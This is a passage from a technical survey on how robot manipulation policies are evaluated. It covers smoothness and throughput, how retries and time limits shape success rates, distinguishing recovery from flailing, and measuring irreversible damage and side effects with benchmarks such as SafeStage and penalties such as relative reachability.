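Cosmic and HiDream-O1-Embodied succeed about equally often, but Cosmic moves almost 1.5 times as fast and much less smoothly. Cosmos3-Edge-Policy moves nearly twice as fast as DreamZero at a similar success rate. GR00T moves more smoothly than π0.5 but succeeds a quarter as often.

More successful systems still tend to move more smoothly. The five most successful systems on the full leaderboard all have SPARC values between −4.0 and −5.1, while four of the five least successful are at −6.9 or worse. Failed rollouts may explain part of this difference, since Yang and colleagues describe the arm moving aimlessly in them.

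SPARC values are comparable only when they come from the same tasks. All five policies that Yang and colleagues tested moved less smoothly on complex tasks than on simple ones. π0.5, for example, scored −7.38 on simple tasks and −10.83 on complex ones. The policies may control the arm worse on complex tasks, but longer tasks also naturally involve more stops and starts.

Gripper speed can also mislead, because an arm can move quickly without completing its task. Completion time is a more direct measure of how fast a policy works. In a test with overexposed lighting, π0.5 and an older relative, π0-FAST, both succeeded every time at simple tasks such as putting a banana in a bowl. π0.5 took 13.9 seconds on average and π0-FAST took 9.6, even though π0.5's gripper moves faster over the whole benchmark.

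RoboLab treats faster motion as better on the grounds that people prefer it, which may not hold for someone sitting next to the arm. Faster motion also makes any collision more forceful. An earlier proposal, *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025), included the time a policy needs to compute its actions, which would help separate slow movement from slow computation.

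Moon and colleagues used RoboLab to test whether a robot can move faster without moving more roughly. They fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations retimed to speed up by different amounts along the path, and compared it with a version they had sped up by the same factor throughout. At 2.4 times the original speed, the retimed policy succeeded more often and had 52% less jerk.

The control software that carries out the policy's commands also affects how fast and smoothly the robot moves. If a command is too fast for the motors, the arm lags behind or stops. Moon and colleagues wrote a controller that slows down only where the robot reaches a limit and joins successive action chunks without a jump. With this controller, a policy trained on the original timing folded a towel in 97% of real trials, compared with 13% with the usual controller. The measured speed and success rate therefore depend on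 both the policy and the controller.

### Throughput

Throughput combines speed and success in one number, the successful completions per unit of robot time. If $\bar{t}$ is the average duration of a rollout in hours, counting failures as well,

$$\text{throughput} = \frac{\mathrm{SR}}{\bar{t}}$$

A policy that succeeds in 90% of attempts and averages 100 seconds per attempt completes 32.4 tasks per hour, while one that succeeds in 95% but averages 150 seconds completes only 22.8. Evaluators should state whether they count the time taken to reset the scene, since this can be a large share of the total time when the task is short.

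Physical Intelligence used throughput to evaluate π∗0.6, a later VLA than π0.5 that learns from its own attempts and from human corrections. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, tested it on a real two-armed robot:

| Task | What counts as success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | One item from a basket, folded and stacked | 200 s |
| Diverse laundry | A button-up shirt, folded and stacked | 500 s |
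| Espresso | A double shot, made and served without a critical mistake such as spilling | 200 s |
| Box assembly | A flat sheet turned into a box, labelled and stacked | 600 s |

People judged each rollout on several points, such as the quality of a fold or damage to a box, and combined these judgments into a single success label. This success rate therefore partly reflects execution quality, unlike LIBERO's.

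Amin and colleagues compared the final model with the version trained only on demonstrations for each task. On the diverse laundry and espresso tasks, throughput more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except diverse laundry. If the espresso policy's success rate rose from roughly 80% to 90%, its successes per attempt increased by only about an eighth, so most of the doubling must have come from shorter attempts. That is plausible because the reward included a penalty for every step.

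In the task with T-shirts and shorts, four robots collected 300 rollouts without human corrections in each of two rounds of training. The first round raised the success rate above 90%, close to its maximum, and the second mainly increased speed. Throughput rose by 50% over both rounds. A team that measured only success rate might have seen little benefit from the second round.

In box assembly, speed and success were harder to separate because most failures came from running out of time. Throughput fell after the first round and then doubled in the second.

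Amin and colleagues also trained a policy on the same T-shirt data with advantage-weighted regression, which gives more weight to the better actions when copying past rollouts. This policy reached a reasonable success rate but was slower and had lower throughput. Comparing the methods by success rate alone would have understated the gap between them.

Throughput also has a limitation, because a failure lowers it only by taking up time. Suppose one policy makes 120 attempts an hour and succeeds in half of them, while another makes 60 and succeeds in 95%. The first has higher throughput, with 60 completions an hour against 57, but it fails 60 times an hour and the second only three times. If each failure spills a cup of coffee, most cafés would choose the second. Amin and colleagues report success rates alongside throughput, so readers can see this difference.

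## Repeated attempts within the time limit

A robot that misses a bowl five times, picks it up on the sixth try and puts it on the plate in time scores 1, the same as a robot that picks it up on the first try. Each further attempt at a step within a rollout is called a retry. The success rate therefore depends on how reliable each try is and how many tries fit within the time limit.

### How tries add up

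Suppose that a single grasp succeeds with probability $p$ and that nothing else in the task can go wrong. If the time limit is $T$ seconds and each try takes $\tau$ seconds, the robot has time for $k$ tries, where $k$ is $T/\tau$ rounded down. If the tries are independent, so that a miss doesn't change the odds of the next try, the rollout fails only when all $k$ tries miss. The probability of that is $(1-p)^k$, which gives

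$$\mathrm{SR} = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If policy A grasps successfully with probability $p = 0.4$ and each try takes 2 seconds, it can try seven times within a 14-second limit and scores $1 - 0.6^7$, or about 97%. If policy B grasps with $p = 0.9$ but carries on with an empty gripper after a miss, it scores 90%. A ranks first, although B's grasp is more than twice as reliable.

| Tries that fit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
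|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A's success rate (%) | 40.0 | 64.0 | 78.4 | 87.0 | 92.2 | 95.3 | 97.2 |

B leads when the time limit is 8 seconds, but an evaluator could put A ahead by raising the limit to 10.

The robot makes its $j$th try only if the first $j-1$ missed, so the average number of tries per rollout is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} (1-p)^{j-1} = \frac{1-(1-p)^k}{p}$$

A averages 2.43 tries per rollout, and B averages 1. If each try has a 5% chance of damaging something, and damage doesn't end the rollout, 100 rollouts will cause about 12 cases of damage with A and about 5 with B.

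Dividing the average number of tries by the success rate gives $1/p$ tries per success, which is 2.5 for A and 1.1 for B. This figure doesn't depend on the time limit. Giving A more time raises its success rate, but each success still takes 2.5 tries on average, with the same wear and risk.

### Where the formula breaks

Some failed tries end the task, for example by knocking the object off the table. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, ends the task with probability $q$ and otherwise changes nothing, the success rate becomes

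$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{p}{p+q}\left[1-(1-p-q)^k\right]$$

With $q = 0.05$, A's score falls from 97% to 87.5%, below B's 90%. Even with unlimited time it couldn't exceed 88.9%.

Policies also repeat errors when they retry. A's 40% success rate per try could be an average over objects, half of which it grasps 80% of the time and half of which it can never grasp. Its first tries would still succeed 40% of the time, but seven tries would raise its success rate to only 50%.

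*Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) reports a repeated error on a real SO-101 arm that practised moving a cube into a tray and back out without anyone resetting the scene. In the first session, the policy for taking the cube out failed twice in a row by hovering 1 to 2 cm above the cube without going down to grasp it. Nothing would have led the software that chose the next task to do anything except run the same policy again.

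A failed attempt can also leave the object or the arm in a position the demonstrations didn't cover. The policy for putting the cube in the tray succeeded the first time when it ran on its own. When each attempt started wherever the arm had last stopped, the policy failed five times out of five, because every demonstration had started from the same home position. Returning the arm to that position between attempts solved the problem.

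With this fix, attempts to put the cube in the tray succeeded about as often right after a failed attempt (8 of 13, or 62%) as they did overall (28 of 47, or 60%). This is consistent with the independence assumption, but with only 13 retries, the true success rate after a failure could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 82%.

A much larger simulated test goes against the assumption. Xu, Sun and Zou (2026), in *Dr. Grasp-RL*, trained a five-fingered hand on a robot arm to grasp objects and tested it on 5,031 new ones, from ten starting states each. To succeed, the hand had to lift the object 18 cm and hold it there for more than 2 seconds, all within 20 seconds. They counted a new attempt each time the fingers touched the object after losing contact for at least 0.3 seconds. A teacher policy used touch and force data from the simulator, and a student policy learned to copy the teacher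 using information that would be available on a real robot.

| Percent | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 92.1 | 88.1 |
| Successes that needed more than one attempt | 14.1 | 19.4 |
| Rollouts that succeeded on the first attempt | 79.1 | 71.0 |
| Of the remaining rollouts, succeeded on the second | 37 | 32 |
| Of those still remaining, succeeded on the third | 19 | 19 |

The last three rows are calculated from the published shares. If the student's tries had been independent, each with a 71% chance of success, three tries would have succeeded 97.6% of the time. The actual rate was 88.1%, even counting successes on the fourth attempt or later. Harder objects probably explain much of the gap, since easy ones rarely need a second attempt. Some rollouts may also have ended before the hand could try again.

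Retries added about 13 percentage points to the teacher's success rate and 17 to the student's. For three competing systems in the same test, at most 0.8% of successes came after the first attempt. Retries explain only part of the gap, because the teacher and the student also did better on first attempts alone than the best of the three, which succeeded on 61.3% of its first attempts.

### Retrying as a skill

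Peng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *FoRe*, describe VLAs that, like Policy B, miss an object and then move to the destination as if they were holding it. They suggest two reasons. After a missed grasp, the arm's position is similar to those recorded while demonstrators were carrying the object, which may lead the policy to carry on. Demonstrations also contain few examples of anyone missing an object and going back for it.

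Their remedy uses three separate policies, one for grasping, one for carrying and placing, and one for retrying. A controller monitors the force on the gripper. If the force drops to almost zero while the gripper is commanded to hold an object, the controller treats the object as lost and switches to the retry policy. When the force returns, it switches back to the carrying policy.

On a version of LIBERO with a suction gripper, the three-policy system raised the success rate of VLA-Adapter from 69.2% to 87.6%. With retries switched off, it reached 76.2%. When the ordinary grasping policy handled the retries, the system reached 82.4%, so about half of the benefit of retries came from trying again, and the rest from using a policy trained on the situations that follow a miss.

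The success rate also depended on when the controller retried. In one variant, the controller used only the force reading, not whether the gripper was supposed to be holding anything. It therefore classified deliberate releases as lost objects, and the success rate fell to 80.1%. On a real arm, the full system raised the success rate of VLA-Adapter from 26.7% to 51.7% and that of π0.5 from 48.3% to 70.0%.

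Long tasks are nearly impossible for a robot that cannot recover from failed attempts. *RoboTeam* (Fan, Xie et al., 2026) tested robot-use agents that controlled between 4 and 16 simulated arms from camera images, in 36 tasks that could last up to 24 hours. The best agent, which ran on gpt-6.1-sol, completed 28 of them. The paper divides each task into its smallest steps, such as placing one cube, and reports that 34% of steps had at least one failed attempt, including steps where the agent later corrected the failure.

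In Mosaic, the arms build a picture out of coloured cubes. The median task has 162 steps, and 23% of steps failed at least once. If the first failed step had ended the run, the agent would have had practically no chance of finishing. Because it could retry, it completed five of the nine Mosaic tasks.

In Relay, where the arms pass long timbers to one another in mid-air, every handover in the median task failed at least once, yet the agent completed eight of the nine tasks. The completion count alone would mislead a factory manager, because a dropped timber does no harm in a simulator but could break something or stop a production line in reality. The RoboTeam researchers consider the share of failed steps more informative about practical use than the number of completed tasks.

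The time limit also affected the comparison between ways of organising the work. After 6 hours, a single agent controlling every arm had completed 14 tasks, while three systems with several agents had each completed 22 or 23. After 24 hours, all four systems had completed between 27 and 29. The final counts alone don't show that the single agent was much slower.

### Telling recovery from flailing

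A policy recovers when it corrects the error in its previous attempt. For example, if the gripper closes 1 cm to the left of a handle, it tries again 1 cm to the right. Flailing is undirected motion that reaches the goal by chance. *ROG-Grasp* (2026) describes behaviour close to flailing in cluttered scenes, where the VLA π0 sometimes moved back and forth between neighbouring vegetables without firmly grasping any of them. If one of those movements had ended in a lucky grasp, the trial could have been counted as a success.

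A recording can help show whether the robot noticed a failure, because a robot that noticed will break off and go back. It can also help show whether the next try differed from the last and whether the change was in the right direction. Photographs of Dr. Grasp-RL's student policy on a real arm show the hand changing its wrist position, finger positions or approach after a failed contact. These changes look like recovery, but the photographs are a few examples chosen for display.

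It takes many recordings to rule out luck. An evaluator using a simulator could save the scene just after a missed grasp and run the policy from that point many times. They could then replay the failed movement from the same point and compare how often each approach succeeded. A policy that adapts should succeed clearly more often than the replayed movement.

Gripper sensors can help diagnose a failed grasp. *A Physical Agentic Loop for Language-Guided Grasping with Execution-State Monitoring* (Wang, Hosseinzadeh and Dayoub, 2026) describes a monitor that uses the gripper's motor effort and closure to classify each grasp as success, empty, slip, weak, stall or timeout. After an empty grasp, the robot retries once, then asks the user what to do if the retry fails. After other failures, it normally stops. The monitor correctly labelled 43 of 50 empty grasps but mislabelled 5 of 50 good grasps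 as empty, so some retries would have made the robot let go of an object it was already holding. In a test of ten trials per version, the system succeeded ten times with the retry and nine times without it.

#### Progress curves

Another approach is to estimate progress throughout the task. In *PRM-as-a-Judge*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this with a process reward model, a network trained to judge progress from images. The model gives each video frame a value $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. From the changes in this value over time, they compute how much progress the robot lost, how often it stalled and how directly it progressed.

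Cumulative regret area (CRA) is the average gap between the current progress and the best so far:

$$\mathrm{CRA} = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(\max_{k \le t}\Phi_k - \Phi_t\right)$$

The stagnation ratio is the share of steps in which progress changes by less than a small threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\mathrm{STR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}| < \epsilon\,\big]$$

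Path-weighted progress length (PPL) compares net progress with all the movement up and down the curve:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \Phi_T \cdot \frac{\max(0,\ \Phi_T - \Phi_0)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}| + \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Here are three invented rollouts, all of which succeed:

| Rollout | Progress | CRA | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
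| One slip, then steady progress | 0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Two complete setbacks, then a sudden success | 0, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0, 1 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

The third curve looks like flailing, but it could also come from a robot that dropped a slippery object twice and changed its grip each time. The curve records how much progress the robot lost and regained. Someone still has to watch the video to tell whether the robot acted on what had gone wrong.

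Clean successes can even be a sign that a policy recovers badly. Ji and colleagues compared five policies in a simulated task in which one robot arm passes a microphone to the other, with 50 rollouts each. Among successful rollouts, with scores multiplied by 100, Diffusion Policy had a PPL of 94.9 and a CRA of 0.26, while π0 had 88.4 and 0.96. But Diffusion Policy succeeded in 44% of its rollouts and π0 in 98%. Ji and colleagues attribute this to Diffusion Policy performing well until something goes wrong, then seldom recovering. Most of its messy rollouts failed, so the average excluded them. A developer who chose the policy with the cleanest successes could therefore pick the less capable one.

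Averages over all rollouts have the opposite problem, because long failures inflate them. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (2026), a report on the winning entry in a RoboEval competition, also notes this. It is therefore best to report separate averages for successes and failures, next to the success rate.

The progress model also makes mistakes. Ji and colleagues tested whether models could tell, from two moments in the same recording, if the robot had advanced or fallen back. The best model was right in 83% of 1,800 cases. For small changes on real robots, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers left out stretches of video in which progress went back and forth, so the test provides little evidence of accuracy on the motion that flailing produces.

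A later version of the toolkit, *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), adds a measure of how much a robot recovers from its largest setback. On RoboDojo's real-world tasks, π0.5 scored 100% on this measure and the next best policy scored 71%. But π0.5 completed only 17% of its rollouts, so its ability to recover did not mean that it could finish the task.

### Time limits and retry rules on real robots

Researchers who test real robots follow very different rules on retries. The strictest example is *SimRetract* (2026), in which a robot takes over a retractor, an instrument that holds tissue aside, from a surgeon working on a model abdomen. The robot gets one grasp attempt per trial, and touching the instrument, the surgeon's hand or the model before grasping counts as a miss.

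*Supervise What Survives* (2026) gives the robot 30 seconds, and the experimenter judges the result at the end. The chess trials of Kripner and Straka allow 60 seconds. *PEAfowl* (2026) allows two minutes and states that the policy may try again after a missed grasp, but the trial fails if a person makes any correction. In *RegHarness* (2026), the operator may reset the scene by hand mid-trial. The robot can retry a failed step up to three times and attempt the whole task a second time after a reset.

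*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) penalizes retries in its benchmark of 30 tabletop tasks on real robots, with ten rollouts per task. A rollout can earn up to ten points for completing the stages of the task, and loses half a point for each retry. The tester stops the rollout after more than four failed retries in a row, or when the score for a stage drops below zero. The paper reports the success rate separately, and retries do not affect it, so a robot can succeed with a very low score.

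The last column below shows what policy A, with its 40% chance of success per try, would score under each rule if every try took 10 seconds and the formula held.

| Study | Limit on time or tries | Policy A's score |
|---|---|---|
| *SimRetract* | One grasp | 40% |
| Wang and colleagues | One retry after an empty grasp | 64% |
| *Supervise What Survives* | 30 seconds | 78% |
| Kripner and Straka | 60 seconds | 95% |
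| Yakefu and colleagues | More than four failed retries in a row | 95% |
| *RegHarness* | Two attempts, three retries per step in each | 98% |
| *PEAfowl* | 2 minutes | 99.8% |

The same grasping ability could therefore produce almost any score from 40% upwards, depending on the rules. Different rules suit different purposes, and a surgeon, for example, has good reason to care about the first grasp. To interpret "95% success", a reader needs to know how many tries the robot had and whether anyone helped.

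Comparing RoboChallenge's two scores sometimes reveals retries that the success rate alone doesn't show. One version of π0.5, trained on many tasks at once, put a cup on a coaster in 7 of 10 rollouts but earned only 63 of the 100 points. Seven flawless successes would have earned 70, so the successful rollouts must have lost at least seven points in total, equivalent to 14 retries, unless the robot skipped some optional stages. A version trained only on that task succeeded 9 times and earned 96 points.

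Evaluators can also count repetition as failure. In *FM-VLA*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) hid a block under one of two identical cups and counted a trial as a failure if the robot lifted the same cup twice. Another task required the robot to press a button a set number of times, from one to three, and an extra click meant failure. Their policy, which has a memory of past forces, found the block in all 18 trials and pressed the button correctly in 13. The standard π0.5 found the block in 13 trials and pressed the button correctly in 2.

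These rules test memory, but they would also detect some flailing. They count only what the robot did to the scene, so a tap too soft to click the button and a fumbled grasp that leaves the cup on the table aren't penalized. The robot also has to open its gripper and stay still for about three seconds at the end. Otherwise, a robot that never stopped pressing would reach the right number of clicks and could count as a success under a rule that accepts the correct count at any moment.

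*Labference* (2026) proposes counting attempted and completed recoveries separately. In all ten trials, a GPT model chose the right laboratory weight for a robot to pick up, but the robot completed the task in only eight. In the two failures, the weight slipped or fell, and the robot tried to grasp it again. Separate counts would show whether a robot that often tries to recover also often succeeds.

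### What another try costs

Stopping a robot after a few failures and calling a person might save the time and wear of further retries. Telrandhe and Sharma tested this with their cube-moving arm. Under one rule, the robot kept trying as long as the cube was within reach. Under the other, it also asked for help after two consecutive failures. They recorded the time, joint movement and human help that each attempt needed, over 51 minutes of robot time.

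| | Keep trying | Ask after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 47 | 32 |
| Success rate | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Execution time spent on failures | 26.6% | 35.7% |
| Execution time per success | 36.9 s | 41.8 s |
| Human interventions per success | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Human time per success | 2.3 s | 10.4 s |

The limit was meant to save effort, but the sessions that used it needed twice as many interventions per success. This is weak evidence that the limit caused the increase. Only two sessions used the limit and three used the first rule, the difference in success rates could easily be chance, and five of the six interventions under the limit came from a single session. Of the 10.4 seconds of human time, 7.1 went on cubes that the robot had knocked out of reach, which happens under either rule. Unnecessary calls caused by the limit accounted for 0.8 seconds.

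Each try risks knocking the cube away, and failures vary in how long they take. Of the 19 failed attempts to put the cube in the tray, 11 ended sooner than a typical success, often because the gripper had dropped the cube beside the tray. Seven ran almost to the 48-second limit. A count of failures doesn't distinguish short ones from long ones.

Telrandhe and Sharma therefore propose to weigh the cost of help against its benefit. Let $\hat{p}_{\text{now}}$ be the estimated chance that a retry succeeds and $\hat{p}_{\text{fresh}}$ the chance after a person has reset the scene. A success took about 50 seconds of robot time and a requested reset took 8.8 seconds of a person's time, so the robot should ask for help when

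$$(\hat{p}_{\text{fresh}} - \hat{p}_{\text{now}}) \times 50 > \lambda \times 8.8$$

where $\lambda$ is the value of a second of the person's time relative to a second of the robot's. With $\lambda = 1$, a reset has to raise the chance of success by about 17 percentage points to be worthwhile.

They replayed the rule on their recordings. At all ten points where it could have called for human help, it called for a retry, because retries had been succeeding as often as fresh starts. If a policy were stuck hovering above the cube, $\hat{p}_{\text{now}}$ would fall with each miss until the rule called for help.

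## Damage that cannot be undone and the state the robot leaves behind

A robot can retry a failed step only if the failure left the scene in a usable state. For example, it can pick up a cube that it dropped beside the tray, but a glass dropped on the floor may shatter.

A change is reversible if the robot can restore the earlier state, or if a person can do so without much effort or expense. The restored scene need not match the earlier one exactly. *From Rollout to Reset* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a starting state by relations, such as "the lemon is on the plate and the plate is on the table", and does not specify exact positions.

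Suppose a robot hits a cup of water while putting a bowl on a plate. If the cup slides 3 cm, the robot can push it back. If the cup tips over, a person can dry the table in a minute, but the water may ruin a laptop if it reaches one. If the cup breaks, someone has to sweep up the pieces and buy another. The bowl ends up on the plate each time, so all three rollouts score 1.

Reversibility also depends on whether someone is around to help. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) counts a cube that falls off the table as an irreversible loss because the robot arm can't reach the floor. A person could pick it up in seconds, but in an unstaffed building the work would stop until someone came. The benchmark's other simulated hazards include burnt-out motors, torn cloth and a box taped shut before it is packed.

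### How resets hide lasting damage

A simulator puts every object back in place before each rollout, so damage can make a policy fail only the rollout in which it happens. On a real robot, a person has to reset the objects, and that work doesn't lower the success rate.

Suppose a policy knocks the object it needs out of reach in a share $\varepsilon$ of rollouts. With a reset after each rollout, this lowers the success rate by at most $\varepsilon$. Without resets, the chance that the object is still within reach after $n$ rollouts is

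$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the loss with resets is at most one percentage point. Without resets, the object is still within reach only 37% of the time after 100 rollouts and 5% after 300.

*CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested two VLAs, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, on simulated pick-and-place tasks when each task starts from the scene the previous one left. After training with a reset before every task, both succeeded about 55% of the time on single tasks in crowded scenes. When they had to do several tasks in a row, OpenVLA succeeded on the second task 26% of the time and SpatialVLA 18% of the time.

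Rare resets also made training much less effective. With a reset after every task, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA both reached 65%. With a reset after every 32 tasks, OpenVLA reached 0% and SpatialVLA 2%, because objects drifted out of reach or fell off the table and the robot could then earn no reward. Returning the arm to its usual pose between tasks raised SpatialVLA to 14%. Also resetting whenever an object had left the robot's reach raised it to 64%.

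Shaik and Venkataraman isolated the effect of irreversibility with a simulated arm that moved a cube near the edge of a table, using reinforcement learning policies rather than VLAs. Without resets, the share of test rollouts that ended with the cube out of reach rose from 10% to 95% as the goal moved closer to the edge. They then added a shelf that caught the cube within the arm's reach. The cube left the table just as often but was never lost. Resets in an ordinary benchmark likewise keep such a fall from being permanent.

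Stopping at the first success, as LIBERO does, also hides damage, because the bowl might have slid off the plate a moment later.

### Safety before, during and after the task

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESTAGE*, kept the simulation running after success. Their benchmark, SafeStage, has 97 tasks, each with an ordinary success check and one safety requirement. Every task has a direct but unsafe solution and at least one safe solution. The requirement concerns one of three stages:

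- **Before (27 tasks).** The robot has to deal with a hazard in the starting scene before it moves the target. In one task it must put a coffee can on a plate, but a bottle is standing on the can. Moving the can first breaks the requirement.
- **During (40 tasks).** The robot has to protect other objects while it works. For example, it must carry a dumbbell well clear of a pair of glasses.
- **After (30 tasks).** The robot has to leave a stable scene. Once the success check passes, the simulator holds the robot still for five seconds and monitors the objects. An orange dropped onto a plate from too high may pass the check and then roll away.

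Luo and colleagues tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7, DreamZero and Cosmos3 Nano without training them on these tasks. They ran each policy 30 times per task with the plain instruction, for a total of 11,640 rollouts. The table gives the results in percent, averaged over the four policies.

| Stage | Success rate | Safe success rate | SBU | Share of successes that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30.5 | 3.8 | 26.7 | 87 |
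| During | 34.8 | 17.1 | 17.7 | 51 |
| After | 35.2 | 5.6 | 29.7 | 84 |
| All tasks | 33.7 | 9.8 | 23.9 | 71 |

In 23.9% of all rollouts, the robot completed the task but broke the requirement. Stopping early hides such violations, most clearly in the "after" tasks, where five out of six successes left the scene unsafe.

Cosmos3 had the highest success rate (52.2%) and the highest safe success rate (15.1%). GR00T broke the fewest requirements in the "after" tasks, but it succeeded in only 10.6% of rollouts overall, so it may rarely have got as far as placing anything.

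Adding safety warnings to the instructions didn't solve the problem. A general request to work safely raised the safe success rate from 9.8% to 10.1%. When the instruction named the hazard and the precaution, such as moving the bottle first, the safe success rate fell to 5.9% and the overall success rate fell to 22.0%. The policies evidently couldn't turn the longer instruction into a safe sequence of movements.

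Luo and colleagues designed every task to draw the robot toward the unsafe route, so the 23.9% does not estimate how often robots would cause trouble in an ordinary kitchen. The violations do seem to be real. People who watched 240 of the rollouts agreed with 96% of the violations the software reported, and the software caught 99% of those people saw.

But many of these violations are easy to undo. Someone can put the orange back on the plate, and a dumbbell that passes too close to the glasses without touching them leaves nothing to undo. SafeStage doesn't measure how hard it would be to restore the scene.

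Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, come closer to measuring permanent damage. An object's health score in their simulator can fall but never recover. For liquids, the loss at each step is

$$d = \Lambda \max(c - C,\ 0)$$

where $c$ is the amount of liquid touching the object, $C$ is the amount it tolerates and $\Lambda$ sets how fast further liquid damages it. A laptop has a low $C$ and a high $\Lambda$, so a spill that would do a waterproof tray no harm can ruin it. In one test, GR00T opened a microwave door in 92% of rollouts but did so without damage in only 4%.

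Balaji and colleagues also compared two policies on a real arm that had to shelve a cereal box and pour water. One policy learned from demonstrations recorded without any display of damage, and the other learned only from demonstrations in which every object stayed at 95 or above. Their success rates over 20 trials each were similar, at 70% and 75%. But only 5% of the first policy's trials were both successful and free of visible damage, such as a toppled bottle or a wet laptop, compared with 65% of the second's.

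### Putting a price on irreversibility

Researchers in reinforcement learning have proposed several general measures of irreversibility that don't require a list of everything the robot might break.

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train two policies together, one to do the task and one to undo it. The second policy learns a value $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, which estimates how well it could restore the starting state if the robot took action $a$ in state $s$. The robot may take the action only if

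$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}$$

In the simplest case, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is the probability that the reset will succeed, so a threshold of 0.4 blocks any action that leaves less than a 40% chance of a successful reset. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78%.

The method has two weaknesses that matter for household robots. The robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one, so it may have to break some glasses before it learns not to. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out, a broken wine glass is worse than a block pushed out of reach.

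Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action as the highest probability, over all policies $\pi$, of ever returning to the state in which the robot took it:

$$\phi(s,a) = \sup_{\pi}\ P_{\pi}(\text{return to } s \mid s, a)$$

Whether a change can be undone is hard to calculate, so Grinsztajn and colleagues estimate it from the order of events. A network learns $\psi(s,s')$, the probability that $s'$ comes after $s$ when both occur in the same recording. A cup may move from left to right or from right to left, which gives a $\psi$ near 0.5. An intact cup always comes before a broken one, which gives a $\psi$ near 1. The robot can then receive a penalty for changes with a high $\psi$ or reject the actions that cause them. They tested the method on pole balancing, a grid world and the puzzle game Sokoban.

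The estimate can mistake something that is never undone in the recordings for something that can't be undone. If every recording shows a bowl moving onto a plate and none shows it coming off, the network will probably class the placement as irreversible. This would be a serious problem with the demonstrations that train most VLAs, because they nearly always run in one direction. Shaik and Venkataraman add that the order of events can't reveal whether an object at rest is stuck, since successive moments look the same. That objection applies to recognising a cube already on the floor, but not to detecting the fall, which has a clear direction.

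Neither method directly measures how much damage the robot did. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, address this by counting the states that the robot can no longer reach. Let $R(x,y)$ be how easily the robot can get from state $x$ to state $y$, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $x$ is the current state and $b$ is the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing, the penalty $D$ is the average loss of reachability over all $N$ possible states:

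$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y} \max\big(0,\ R(b,y) - R(x,y)\big)$$

When people are in the room, it matters that the penalty compares the scene with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. If the penalty compared the scene with its starting state, a robot could reduce the penalty by stopping someone from eating their lunch, because eating it is also irreversible.

Suppose each cup on a shelf is either intact or broken. Breaking one cup rules out the half of the states in which that cup is intact, so the penalty is 0.5. The table compares this penalty with a simpler one that depends only on whether the robot can restore the original state.

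| Cups broken | Simple penalty | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 |

With the simple penalty, a robot that has broken one cup has no incentive to avoid breaking the rest. Relative reachability provides one, but it shrinks rapidly with each cup broken. It also penalizes breaking an heirloom and breaking a jam jar equally unless someone weights the states, which Krakovna and colleagues suggest as future work. They tested the measure only in grid worlds and state that the exact calculation isn't feasible in anything more complex.

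Of these three proposals, only learned resets appear to have been tried with VLAs, with mixed results. Wu and colleagues trained SpatialVLA to move objects back to valid positions as an extra task. This extra training worked no better than occasional resets alone, because the reset task was as hard to learn as the original and the robot could lose objects while practising it. Jiang and colleagues had more success using separately trained VLA skills, such as closing a drawer or returning a lemon to its plate, with a language model to choose their order. Their system restored the starting relations after 76 of 100 rollouts on a real arm. They assume that the skills can undo anything the tested policy does, so the system cannot handle irreversible damage such as a broken plate.

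Recognising a hazard may not be enough to prevent damage. In one of Shaik and Venkataraman's tests, a cube started close to the table edge and was already sliding outwards. Their software predicted the falls very accurately, but at the hardest setting the cube fell in 95% of rollouts with or without the software, because the arm couldn't get in front of it.

### Changes the task requires

Many useful tasks are irreversible. *Do-Undo Bench* (2025), a test for image generators, contrasts opening a drawer, which can be undone by closing it, with cutting paper. Pouring sauce and gluing a handle are also hard to undo. A rule against irreversible change would prevent a robot from doing such tasks, and a measure that counted every irreversible change as damage would penalize a robot even for cooking well.

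Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a vase that stands in the robot's way and an omelette that requires broken eggs. They subtract a penalty, $\beta D$, from the task reward, where $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Suppose an omelette is worth 10 points and $\beta$ is 8. Breaking two eggs subtracts $8 \times 0.75 = 6$ points, so the omelette is still worth making. Breaking the vase subtracts 4 points, so the robot should walk around it if the detour reduces the reward by less than that.

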